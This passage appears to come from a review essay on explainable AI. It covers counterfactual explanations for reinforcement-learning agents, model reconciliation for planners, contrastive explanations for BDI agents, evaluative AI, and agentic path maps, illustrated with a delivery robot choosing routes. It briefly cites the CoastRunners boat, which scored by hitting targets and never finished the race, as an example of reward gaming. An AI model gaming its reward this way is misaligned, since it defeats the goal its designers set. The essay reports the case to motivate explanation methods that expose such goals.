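The system's main limitation is that all its alternatives are near misses of the chosen shot, so a beginner who would have placed a second guard does not find out where that would have led. Silva and colleagues also expect the method to teach only ideas that a single feature can express. If a strategy depends on a combination of features, or on a feature missing from the list, the pictures may not show it.

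### Turning the user's question into a rival policy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues start from the alternative the user asks about. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

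The system could simply force the agent to make those moves, but then the simulation would not show how the agent itself would behave while trying to follow the suggestion. Van der Waa and colleagues instead add a bonus to the values that guide it:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

*Q_t* holds the agent's learned values, *Q_I* adds value to the moves in the user's question, and *Q_f* guides the rival policy, the foil. The method aims for a bonus just large enough to make the agent prefer the suggested moves, and multiplies it by a weight that falls with the distance *d* from the present state:

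$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 3σ it is about 0.0001, so by then the agent has returned to its own policy. The explanation's designer can choose a larger σ to make the agent follow the user's suggestion for longer.

The system then simulates both policies. Coordinates and rewards would mean little to most users, so trained classifiers translate the simulated steps into named situations, such as being next to the forest, and named outcomes, such as falling into a trap. Designers can mark each outcome as good or bad. The system then compares the situations and outcomes from the two policies. It can report only those unique to the agent's policy, or all those that occur under only one of the two policies.

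For the delivery robot, the one-sided list would contain only the six extra steps, because the slip the robot avoids is an event in the corridor. The user wouldn't learn the reason for the detour. The two-sided list could include the slip, but not if the system simulates only the most likely course of events, which is one option in the paper. The robot doesn't slip on the most likely trip through the corridor, so the detour would look pointless. The paper's other option, a Markov chain, keeps the probabilities of the possible events and so would preserve the 0.3 chance of slipping.

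Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of the next action, and more information to less. The study measured preference rather than understanding, and the researchers suspect that the next action was too obvious to need explaining in the simple grid they used. Yet Saulières counts 90 works that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences.

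### Showing the path not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* and test it with simulated cars on a motorway. At a given moment, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for another seven steps. The user watches both paths in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been, so the explanation doesn't require a list of named outcomes.

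An agent makes far too many choices for a user to watch every comparison. COViz can therefore select the moments at which the choice made the most difference, measured by the gap between the values of the two final states:

$$Im(s_i) = \bigl|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\bigr|$$

*V* is the agent's own estimate of how good a state is, *p* marks the path it took, *q* marks the alternative, and *k* is the number of steps. In the study, each user saw four such moments for each agent.

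Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action because they think it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. But the agent's own estimates determine which action is second-best, and the user may have had another in mind. The software could be adapted to let users choose the action, but the researchers leave that for later work.

Forcing only one action causes another problem, since the agent may immediately undo it. Suppose the slippery patch lies in the middle of the corridor, and COViz makes the delivery robot take one step in. Continuing would now be worth 20 − 7 − 9 = 4 points, while turning back and taking the detour would be worth 20 − 15 = 5. The robot turns back, so the user never learns what would have happened further along the corridor.

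Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem. They first tried selecting the moments when the agent's estimates for two actions differed most, but the agent then returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work, which is close to what van der Waa's fading bonus does.

### Splitting the reward by source

A video of two paths still leaves the user to guess why the agent preferred one of them. A car that earns most of its reward in the right-hand lane has to change lanes to get there, and a viewer might conclude that it likes changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues therefore combine COViz with reward decomposition, a method that Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019. It divides the expected value of each action into parts with separate names:

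$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each *c* is one source of reward, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. For each source, the user sees one bar for the chosen action and one for the alternative. The bars come from the agent's neural network, which has a separate output for each source, so the designers have to divide up the reward before training it.

For the delivery robot, the detour scores the same as the corridor for arriving, 6 points lower for steps and 9 points higher for slips. This breakdown lets users check the robot's goals against their own. Someone who minds a slip half as much as the robot does can replace the 9 with 4.5 and find that the corridor is better for them. Similar bars for the CoastRunners boat would have shown that its expected score came from hitting targets and none of it from finishing the race.

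However, the bars show little about which events the robot expects. A user can see that it expects to lose 9 points to slips in the corridor, but not whether it expects frequent slips or an occasional bad fall. The videos can help show this, and in Amitai and colleagues' trials, people identified the agents' preferences better with both bars and videos than with either alone.

With many sources of reward, the bars become hard to read. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* describes an agent that predicts named properties of the future for each action and calculates the action's value from them, so users can compare actions by these properties. When there are too many properties to compare easily, the method looks for a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the robot's case,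 avoiding slips would be enough, since 9 is more than 6. This summary is convenient for a user who shares the robot's goals, but a user who doesn't would also need to know about the extra steps.

### Finding what would have prevented a failure

When a strategy has ended badly, the user may want to know what the agent should have done instead. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car crash. A counterfactual state might show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, but this is little help if another vehicle was blocking that lane. Their method goes back a few steps before the crash and searches for actions that would have avoided it.

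The user or developer first has to define what counts as a failure, which could be a crash or simply using too much fuel. The search then assesses each sequence of actions by five properties:

- *Validity*: the sequence avoids the failure if everything outside the agent's control happens as it did before.
- *Proximity*: the new actions are similar to the original ones.
- *Sparsity*: few actions change.
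- *Stochastic uncertainty*: despite the name, this is the probability that the sequence still avoids the failure when chance events turn out differently, so a high value is good.
- *Recency*: the changes come shortly before the failure.

Validity is required, but the other four can conflict. For example, braking slightly at the last moment is a small change, but it may work only if the car in front behaves exactly as before. An evolutionary algorithm therefore keeps a range of sequences that make different compromises. One user might prefer a sequence where the car slows down, while another who is in a hurry might prefer one where it changes lanes.

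Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on 247 crashes on a simulated motorway, going back five steps each time. It found a way to avoid 89% of them, compared with 53% for the best of the simpler methods that changed only one action. On average, its sequences also avoided the crash in 85% of simulated variations. In a second test, it found a way to save each of 62 tomato plants that had died in a farming simulation, often by harvesting sooner, although these solutions scored zero for robustness to changes in the weather.

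This is useful for repairing a policy, but it can mislead someone judging a decision. If the delivery robot had only a 0.1 chance of slipping in the corridor, the corridor would be worth 12 − 3 = 9 points, more than the detour's 6, and the robot would be right to use it. On the one trip in ten when it slipped, ACTER could truthfully report that the detour would have prevented the accident and would do so every time. None of the five properties accounts for the points lost on the extra steps, so the user might well conclude that the robot had made a mistake when it had only been unlucky. In a trial, the sequences didn't make participants any better at diagnosing crashes than explanations that only pointed out which action to change.

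### Comparing two courses of action to expose a learned reward

Splitting the reward by source works when designers have written the reward themselves. In reward learning, a system infers the reward from human demonstrations or people's judgements of its behaviour, and it may infer the wrong one. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, try to show people which behaviour a learned reward favours.

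Each explanation shows two short courses of action that start from the same state, with the average reward per step for each. In one example, a car that drives straight ahead gets +4 and a car that swerves towards the next lane gets +2. A user might infer that the reward penalises swerving, and can then ask whether it should. The explanation is meant to show which behaviour the system's reward favours, which matters when a strange strategy may serve the wrong goal.

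There are countless possible pairs, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria.

| Criterion | What the search favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | Two courses of action that are otherwise similar |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those the user has already seen |
| State importance | A starting point where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
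| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, which an agent trained on that reward might really choose |
| Sparsity | Short courses of action |

The search maximises a weighted sum of these criteria. Two courses of action usually have to be long or quite different before their rewards differ much, so validity often conflicts with sparsity and proximity. Wehner and colleagues compared two search methods. A tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation. The other method, which departs from the original course for a few steps and then follows the agent's policy, took about 5 seconds but found slightly worse pairs.

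They tested the explanations in a grid that represents a burning building, where an agent rescues people and uses a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 points for each rescue and 1 point for each step using the extinguisher. A learning algorithm inferred a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, and the explanations had to convey this inferred reward.

The test used a neural network in place of a human. The network was trained on 800 explanations, each described by 46 features of the two courses of action, such as how many people the agent saved. It then predicted the learned reward for courses of action it had not seen, and the difference in reward between pairs. It predicted best when trained on explanations from the tree search, and much worse when trained on randomly chosen pairs. Even at best, the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward was only 0.60, leaving nearly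 two thirds of the variation unexplained.

It is hard to say what this means for people, because nobody is going to study 800 pairs of routes or keep 46 features in mind. The network learned most when the search prioritized large differences in reward, and prioritizing short explanations hardly helped it. But Wehner and colleagues warn that people can consider only a few features at once and may need short explanations. The test also measured only how well the network could predict the learned reward, not whether anyone could use the explanations to notice where the learned reward differed from the true one, which a user worried about the system's goals would need to do.

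### What each method needs

These methods ask more of a system's designers than a counterfactual state does, because someone has to work out what would have happened next.

| Method | What the user sees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues' curling system | Similar shots and their effect on the chance of winning | A simulator, a model of players' errors and a list of named features |
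| Van der Waa and colleagues' rival policy | Consequences that differ between two policies | A given or learned model of what actions lead to, and classifiers for named situations and outcomes |
| COViz | A video of both paths | A simulator that can return to an earlier state, and the agent's estimates of value |
| Reward decomposition | Expected reward from each source | A reward divided into named parts before training |
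| ACTER | Actions that would have prevented a failure | A definition of failure, and a simulator that can replay chance events or vary them |
| Wehner and colleagues' paired trajectories | Two courses of action and their rewards | A simulator that can return to an earlier state, and access to the learned reward and the agent's policy |

Games and simulated motorways supply most of this easily, which helps to explain why researchers use them. A real delivery robot can't go back to the entrance of the corridor and try again. Someone would have to build a model of the building, including the chance of slipping, and an error in that figure would carry over into the comparison of 6 with 3. The designers would also have to choose which consequences to name. If they included time and damage to the parcel but not the risk of blocking a fire exit, a user who cared about the exit could not use the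 comparison to judge which route was better.

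## The view that explanation should start from what the user expected

A strategy looks odd only to someone who expected a different one. On this view, the explainer should find out what the user expected and correct the belief behind it. Somebody who thinks the delivery robot's corridor is dry will value it at 12 points and the detour at 6. They understand the robot's goal and have done the arithmetic correctly, but they don't know that the floor is wet and the robot slips on three trips in ten. Once they know this, they can lower the corridor's value by 9 points, to 3, and see for themselves that the detour is better.

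Other users might misjudge the two routes for different reasons.

| What the user believes | Corridor | Detour | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 12 | 6 | The chance of slipping is 0.3 |
| A slip costs only 5 points | 10.5 | 6 | The robot loses 30 points for a slip |
| The detour takes 20 steps | 3 | 0 | The detour takes 14 steps |

Telling the second or third user about the wet floor would not help, because they already know. A full comparison of the routes would serve all three users, but each would have to find the one line they didn't already know, which gets harder as plans get longer. The second user also learns something about the robot's goals. If they still think 5 points is a reasonable penalty, they have found a good reason to object to the detour.

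### The smallest correction that makes the plan look best

In AI planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, this approach is called model reconciliation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complained that explanations from earlier planners were a "soliloquy", based only on the planner's own model of the problem. A model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. The user also has a model, which may differ from the planner's on any of these points.

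Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block somewhere, it picks up the block, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger will think tucking the arm is a wasted step. One correction is enough to explain the step: the robot can move only when its arm is tucked.

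Let *M^R* be the planner's model and *M^H* the user's. *C(π, M)* is the cost of a plan π according to model *M*, and *C\*_M* is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model. The planner has chosen a plan π\* that is the cheapest in its own model but not in the user's:

$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}, \qquad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M^H* into a new model, *M̂*. Every correction has to agree with the planner's model. The explanation is complete if π\* is the cheapest plan in *M̂*, and a minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that achieves this:

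$$\mathcal{E} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} \bigl|\Gamma(\widehat{M}) \,\triangle\, \Gamma(M^H)\bigr| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Γ converts a model into a list of statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", and △ returns the statements that appear in only one of two lists. The search starts with the user's model and applies single corrections, then pairs, and so on until the plan is the best one under the corrected model.

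In tests on BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues put ten errors into the user's model. Two or three corrections were enough to explain each plan. On one problem, the search for these corrections took 18 seconds when the user's model had three errors and nearly two hours when it had ten.

A short explanation can also stop being enough once the user learns more. Suppose the person watching Fetch finds out that the robot has to lower its torso before moving. They don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they now think the plan is missing a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids this problem by including both facts. Nothing else they learn from the planner's model would then make this plan look wrong.

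The planner could avoid explaining anything by doing what the user expects, but this can mean following a worse plan. In a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used maps of a disaster area where rubble had blocked some paths and opened others. The robot's best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5, compared with 16 for the routes that looked best on the human's old map.

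The follow-up also tested whether people could use the corrections. Twenty-seven participants played a commander with an outdated map and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best possible or only workable. They could give up a few points for an explanation that corrected their map, and those who did usually judged the route correctly. This is encouraging, but the researchers had drawn the outdated maps, so they knew exactly what each participant believed. They also warned participants of a heavy penalty for approving a route that couldn't be followed, but every route shown could be followed, so the trial tested whether people could recognise a good plan and not whether they could catch a robot whose own map was wrong.

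### What the planner has to know about the user

Outside an experiment, the planner rarely has the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that this model would have to be learned, but their paper assumes the planner already has it, in the same format as its own. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life. It points out that stating everything one believes is cumbersome, and that users may not realise some object or action is missing from the robot's model. Its system gives the user's question and the robot's data to a language model, which predicts where the user's model differs from the robot's.

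Planners can also estimate the user's model from past interactions, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests, although at worst the estimate starts out empty. Or they can look for an explanation that works for every model the user might plausibly have. If the delivery robot couldn't tell which of the three users in the table it was talking to, it would have to give all three corrections, and each user would hear two things they already knew.

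Even with a perfect model of the user, there may be several explanations of the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others, although they are equivalent in theory. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), most of the work deals with actions whose results are certain, though researchers have begun to extend it to decisions with uncertain results, such as whether to risk crossing a wet floor.

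A deeper limitation is that the definition assumes the user can plan as well as the planner. A shogi beginner may know the rules, the position and the aim of the game, and so have no errors in their model. But AlphaZero's king move still looks dangerous to them, because they can't look far enough ahead to see that it is safe. The shortest explanation would then be empty, because there is no false belief to correct. This problem appeared to some extent even with the simple maps in the 2018 trial, where participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this partly to the penalties for mistakes and partly to the effort of working out routes. Model reconciliation is therefore better suited to explaining a plan that depends on a fact the user lacks, such as a wet floor, than a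 move whose merits the user can't work out.

This approach can also mislead users, because every correction moves them closer to the planner's model, even where that model is wrong. Suppose the real chance of slipping in the corridor is 0.05, so the robot should have gone that way. A user who believed this would be told that the chance is 0.3. If they accepted that figure, the detour would look best and the explanation would count as complete, although it had replaced a true belief with a false one. If they rejected it because they knew the building, they would have found the robot's mistake, but the explanation would have failed by the formal definition.

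The explanation would at least have shown them which figure to check. An explanation can expose a bad goal in the same way, and a single correction would have been enough for the makers of the CoastRunners boat. Users need to treat the corrections as claims they may dispute. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would let them correct the robot's model as well. But its planned experiment gives both sides incomplete but true information, so it would not test what happens when the robot's model contains something false.

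### Keeping only the reasons that bear on the foil

Finding out which alternative the user had in mind takes less information than finding out everything they believe. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses this alternative, called the foil, to filter an agent's reasons. The method applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, for which designers write out goals and the possible ways of achieving them as a tree. Unlike a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, these agents have explicit reasons that a program can look up.

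In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Asked why it fetched its own card, it has six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
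- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the explanation gives only two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The algorithm drops any goal that both options would serve, and either card would have got the agent into the kitchen. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that users ask about the first action that surprised them. It keeps the reasons that apply from the point in the tree where the two options separate.

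Often the user asks only "why did you do that?" The algorithm then considers every alternative the agent could have begun instead, and keeps a reason if it is relevant to any of them:

$$\mathcal{E}_{X/?} = \bigcup_{f \,\in\, vf(X)} \mathcal{E}_{X/f}$$

*X* is the action, *vf(X)* is the set of possible foils, and 𝓔 is the set of reasons for choosing *X* over the foil *f*. In the coffee example, this restores all six reasons, because the user might have expected the agent to go to the shop. The filter helps little there unless the agent knows what the user expected.

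When the system does know what the user expected, its explanation can be much shorter. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew.

### A trial in which the system was always right

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He received 161 responses and kept 104, after removing participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Everyone read about two systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

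Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, while the medians with full explanations were between 3 and 3.17. But the medians with no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation produced a statistically significant gain over none. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can put people off.

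The full explanations in the trial were clumsy. When the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its reasons included that it had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to collect everything it needed. In two drone scenarios, the full explanation mentioned a task of guiding a first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions left out this confusing statement, which may account for some of their advantage.

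None of the six scenarios showed a system acting wrongly. The robot mixed batter by hand because it had no mixer, and the drone headed for a charging station when its battery was low. More trust was always the right response, so the trial did not test whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a mistake or would also make them trust a faulty system more. Most of the actions weren't surprising either, so participants may have had no alternative in mind.

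In one scenario, the system guessed the foil badly. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air. But someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake just then would want to know that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed that fact. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff thinks this may be because the foil was unlikely.

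### Asking the user for the foil

The obvious way to learn what the user expected is to ask them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues let users give the planner their expectation as a constraint. A user who asks why the delivery robot didn't take the corridor adds a rule that it must, and the planner computes the best plan under that rule. The user doesn't have to explain why they expected the corridor, but they have to find their own misunderstanding by comparing the outcomes.

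Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply a similar idea to a program that schedules hospital nurses. The user fills in a question template, for example to ask why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on a certain date. The program then makes a schedule in which he does, and reports which rules this would break. In Howard's case, another nurse, Yanni, would lose the day shift she prefers.

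The program had too many possible schedules to check, so it stopped searching after five seconds and used the latest one it had found. Its explanation was that every possible schedule would violate some rule, but the search had not established this. Twelve people answered a survey about this explanation and a simpler one. Nine said Howard's explanation made sense at once, and the other three had to reread it. Five of the twelve wanted more information. The survey had no question about whether the schedule was good.

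Asking only works if users have an alternative in mind and can express it. A beginner who thinks a shogi move "looks wrong" may not be able to name a better one. Users may also want different comparisons. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people rank six styles of explanation for decisions such as a loan refusal or a film recommendation. Some explanations compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, others with their own past, and others with a hypothetical version of themselves. Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall, and preferences varied with the situation and people's characteristics.

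### Predicting what a person would have chosen

Instead of asking users what they expected, a system can predict it from other people's choices. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2025) tested this in a task where people chose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional character. One character was an inactive 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and who liked indoor group activities. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggested pilates. It explained that resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary, "unilateral" explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including points on which resistance training might do just as well.

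The system scores each exercise *y* for a character *x* by adding up how well it suits their fitness, goals and preferences:

$$f(x,y) = w^{\top} g(x,y)$$

Here *g* measures the match on each point and *w* holds the weights. The researchers fitted one set of weights, *w_e*, to the choices of an expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement), and another set to the choices of laypeople working without help. The second set predicts the foil, the exercise that a typical person would pick. To find out where the AI's suggestion and the foil differ, the system compares them using the expert's weights:

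$$\Delta g = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

The symbol ∘ means that the system multiplies each match by its own weight without adding up the results. Positive entries in Δ*g* are points where the AI's suggestion is better, and negative entries are points where the foil is better. GPT-4 then turns these differences into sentences and adds any general knowledge the reader needs, such as the fact that pilates stretches the muscles.

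The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI, and one received unilateral explanations. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with another exercise before they decided. This was the predicted human choice for one group and a random exercise for the other. The last group chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with their own answer. All participants answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more alone. Their scores on the final 5, adjusted for their scores on the first 5, measured how much they had learned.

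| Group | Correct during the 14 questions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 56% | 47% |
| User's own choice as foil | 57% | 43% |
| Random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Unilateral explanation | 58% | 39% |
| No AI | 31% | 32% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who read unilateral explanations, and did about as well while the AI was helping. The gain was a modest 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted. But it is relevant to non-experts, because knowing more about exercise should help them judge a later suggestion on its merits.

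The case for guessing the foil well is less certain. The predicted foil beat the random one by 6 points, which was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in this task even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way. They also used one model for everybody, although people's choices varied widely, and expect that a model of each individual would do better. Surprisingly, contrasting the AI's suggestion with the participant's actual choice did no better than contrasting it with the predicted foil, and people in that group also felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions. Among participants who saw the predicted foil, those who scored high on a test of open-mindedness got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

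The explanations did not help people reject bad advice. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 14 questions, and every group that had its help followed its wrong suggestions 53% to 60% of the time. On those questions, people with an AI got 14% right, compared with 29% for people without one. Seeing the predicted foil made no difference to overreliance compared with a unilateral explanation.

This result may be partly due to how the researchers created the errors. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose anyway, and the foil was the next most likely wrong answer. The explanation then gave true reasons for preferring a poor exercise to a worse one and did not mention the best. A participant who compared only the two exercises mentioned would have been right to prefer the AI's suggestion but would still have answered incorrectly.

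## The view that users should see the alternatives and decide for themselves

When the AI in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise trial was wrong, it still had true reasons to offer. Any explanation that supports a single choice can mislead in this way, because almost every option has something in its favour. The delivery robot's detour avoids slips and the corridor saves six steps, so the robot could give a true and sensible reason for either route. A user who hears one of these reasons learns very little about whether the robot chose well. On this view, a system should set out the evidence for and against each option, and the user should decide.

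The robot's display would then show that the corridor takes 8 steps with a 0.3 chance of slipping, and that the detour takes 14 steps with no risk. A user in a hurry may still choose the corridor, and may be right to. It saves six steps, so it is better for anyone who would rather slip than walk 20 extra steps (0.3 × 20 = 6). The robot treats a slip as equivalent to 30 extra steps, but users can now decide based on how much they themselves dislike slipping. The robot's figures still have to be right. If the real chance of slipping is 0.05, the display could mislead the user as badly as a recommendation would.

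### Bluster and Prudence

Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that and any other option you raise, but never tells you which to choose. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

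Miller thinks contrastive explanations resemble Bluster because they tell the user why another option is not the best, but not why it might be right. They also compare every option with the recommended one, so they don't help a user who is deciding between two others.

Miller's alternative follows research showing that people reach difficult judgements by forming a few hypotheses, then looking for evidence that supports or undermines each one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only supports the system's recommendation gives people nothing to test it with.

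Miller illustrates the idea with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the other two diagnoses in the same way.

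Miller recommends this for important but infrequent decisions, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to think. He admits that it will probably take more effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. It also doesn't help people work out how much they care about each outcome, which the user in a hurry has to know before choosing the corridor.

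This view also relies on the user's own knowledge. A doctor knows how much weight to give itchiness, but a shogi beginner who reads that a move exposes the king and controls the centre doesn't know which matters more, and may be no better off.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Early trials have produced conflicting results on whether the approach improves decisions. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. People who saw evidence for and against each possible answer, without a recommendation, decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation. However, they were slightly more likely to reject the AI's answer when it was right.

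Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. One group had no help, a second saw a recommendation, a third saw the evidence, and a fourth saw both. The evaluative AI group could press one button to see the evidence that the person's income was above the median and another to see the evidence against. This group made no better decisions than the others, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

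Differences between the two designs could explain this. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Kornowicz also took the evidence from the AI model, by calculating how much each fact raised or lowered the model's estimate. Someone who compares the facts that raised the estimate with those that lowered it can roughly work out what the model would have recommended, so hiding the recommendation may not have changed much.

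Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect of the display, because two groups can be equally accurate while one misses more themes and the other sees more that aren't there. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a test in which 290 people judged whether a certain theme was present, with no AI help or one of four kinds. The test measured how well people could distinguish when the theme was present from when it was absent, and separately how ready they were to say it was present.

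Researchers are still working out how a system should assemble and weigh the evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a system on computational argumentation, in which programs represent arguments and the conflicts between them. Yin, Miller and colleagues want users to be able to contest the evidence as well as read it. Someone who knew that the robot's figure of 0.3 was wrong could then challenge it.

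### Choices that an agent doesn't announce

In the cases so far, the user knew there was a choice to make. People who give a long task to a language-model agent often don't, because the agent settles many questions they never thought to ask. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds the price correct and tells the agent to buy the tickets. But the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state, and the aquarium demands a surcharge on the day of the visit.

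The agent correctly answered the question the teacher asked, but the price was wrong for this class. A fuller explanation of the price might not have helped unless it mentioned residency. The teacher needed a counterfactual outcome, the price for children from out of state.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a display of such alternatives an Agentic Path Map. The agent finishes the task without interrupting the user, then shows where it could have chosen differently and what the results would have been.

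### One analysis, three or nine

They tested the idea on 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to draw up a set of alternative analyses themselves. The study used two questions, whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers chose nine defensible analyses specified by experts. These differed in such things as the statistical model and the other factors they took into account, and their results ranged from negative to positive.

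Participants gave their best guess, saw results they were told came from an AI, and guessed again. For one question, they saw only the analysis with either the highest or the lowest result. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just three (the lowest, median and highest).

The researchers measured how far a result pulled people's guesses by its weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{initial guess}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial guess}}$$

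Suppose someone first guesses 1 and then sees a result of 5. The weight is 0 if they stay at 1, 3/4 = 0.75 if they move to 4, and 1 if they move to 5. When participants saw several results, the researchers used the extreme result that the guess had moved towards. If the same person saw −3, 1 and 5 and moved to 2, the weight would be 1/4 = 0.25.

| Measure | Average change when people saw alternatives |
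|---|---|
| Weight of advice given to an extreme result | −0.28 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds |
| Mental effort due to the task's complexity (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.67 |
| Mental effort due to the presentation (same scale) | +0.41 |
| Mental effort that helps learning (same scale) | +0.18 |

The fall in weight of advice is a standardised effect of −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. Final guesses were also closer to the median of the nine results. The small rise in useful effort may be due to chance. People's stated uncertainty hardly changed, which is surprising because the analyses they saw disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

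Showing people nine analyses added little to showing them three. People who saw nine gave slightly less weight to extreme results, but the groups were too small to be sure of the difference. They also reported slightly less of the effort that helps learning.

Participants seldom came up with alternatives unaided. When asked what they would do next, only six named a specific change to the analysis, and another ten said more vaguely that they would try other models or factors. One of them admitted being too "rusty" to think of suitable methods. This is the best argument for displaying the alternatives, because telling novices to question the agent's choices only works if they know what the other choices were.

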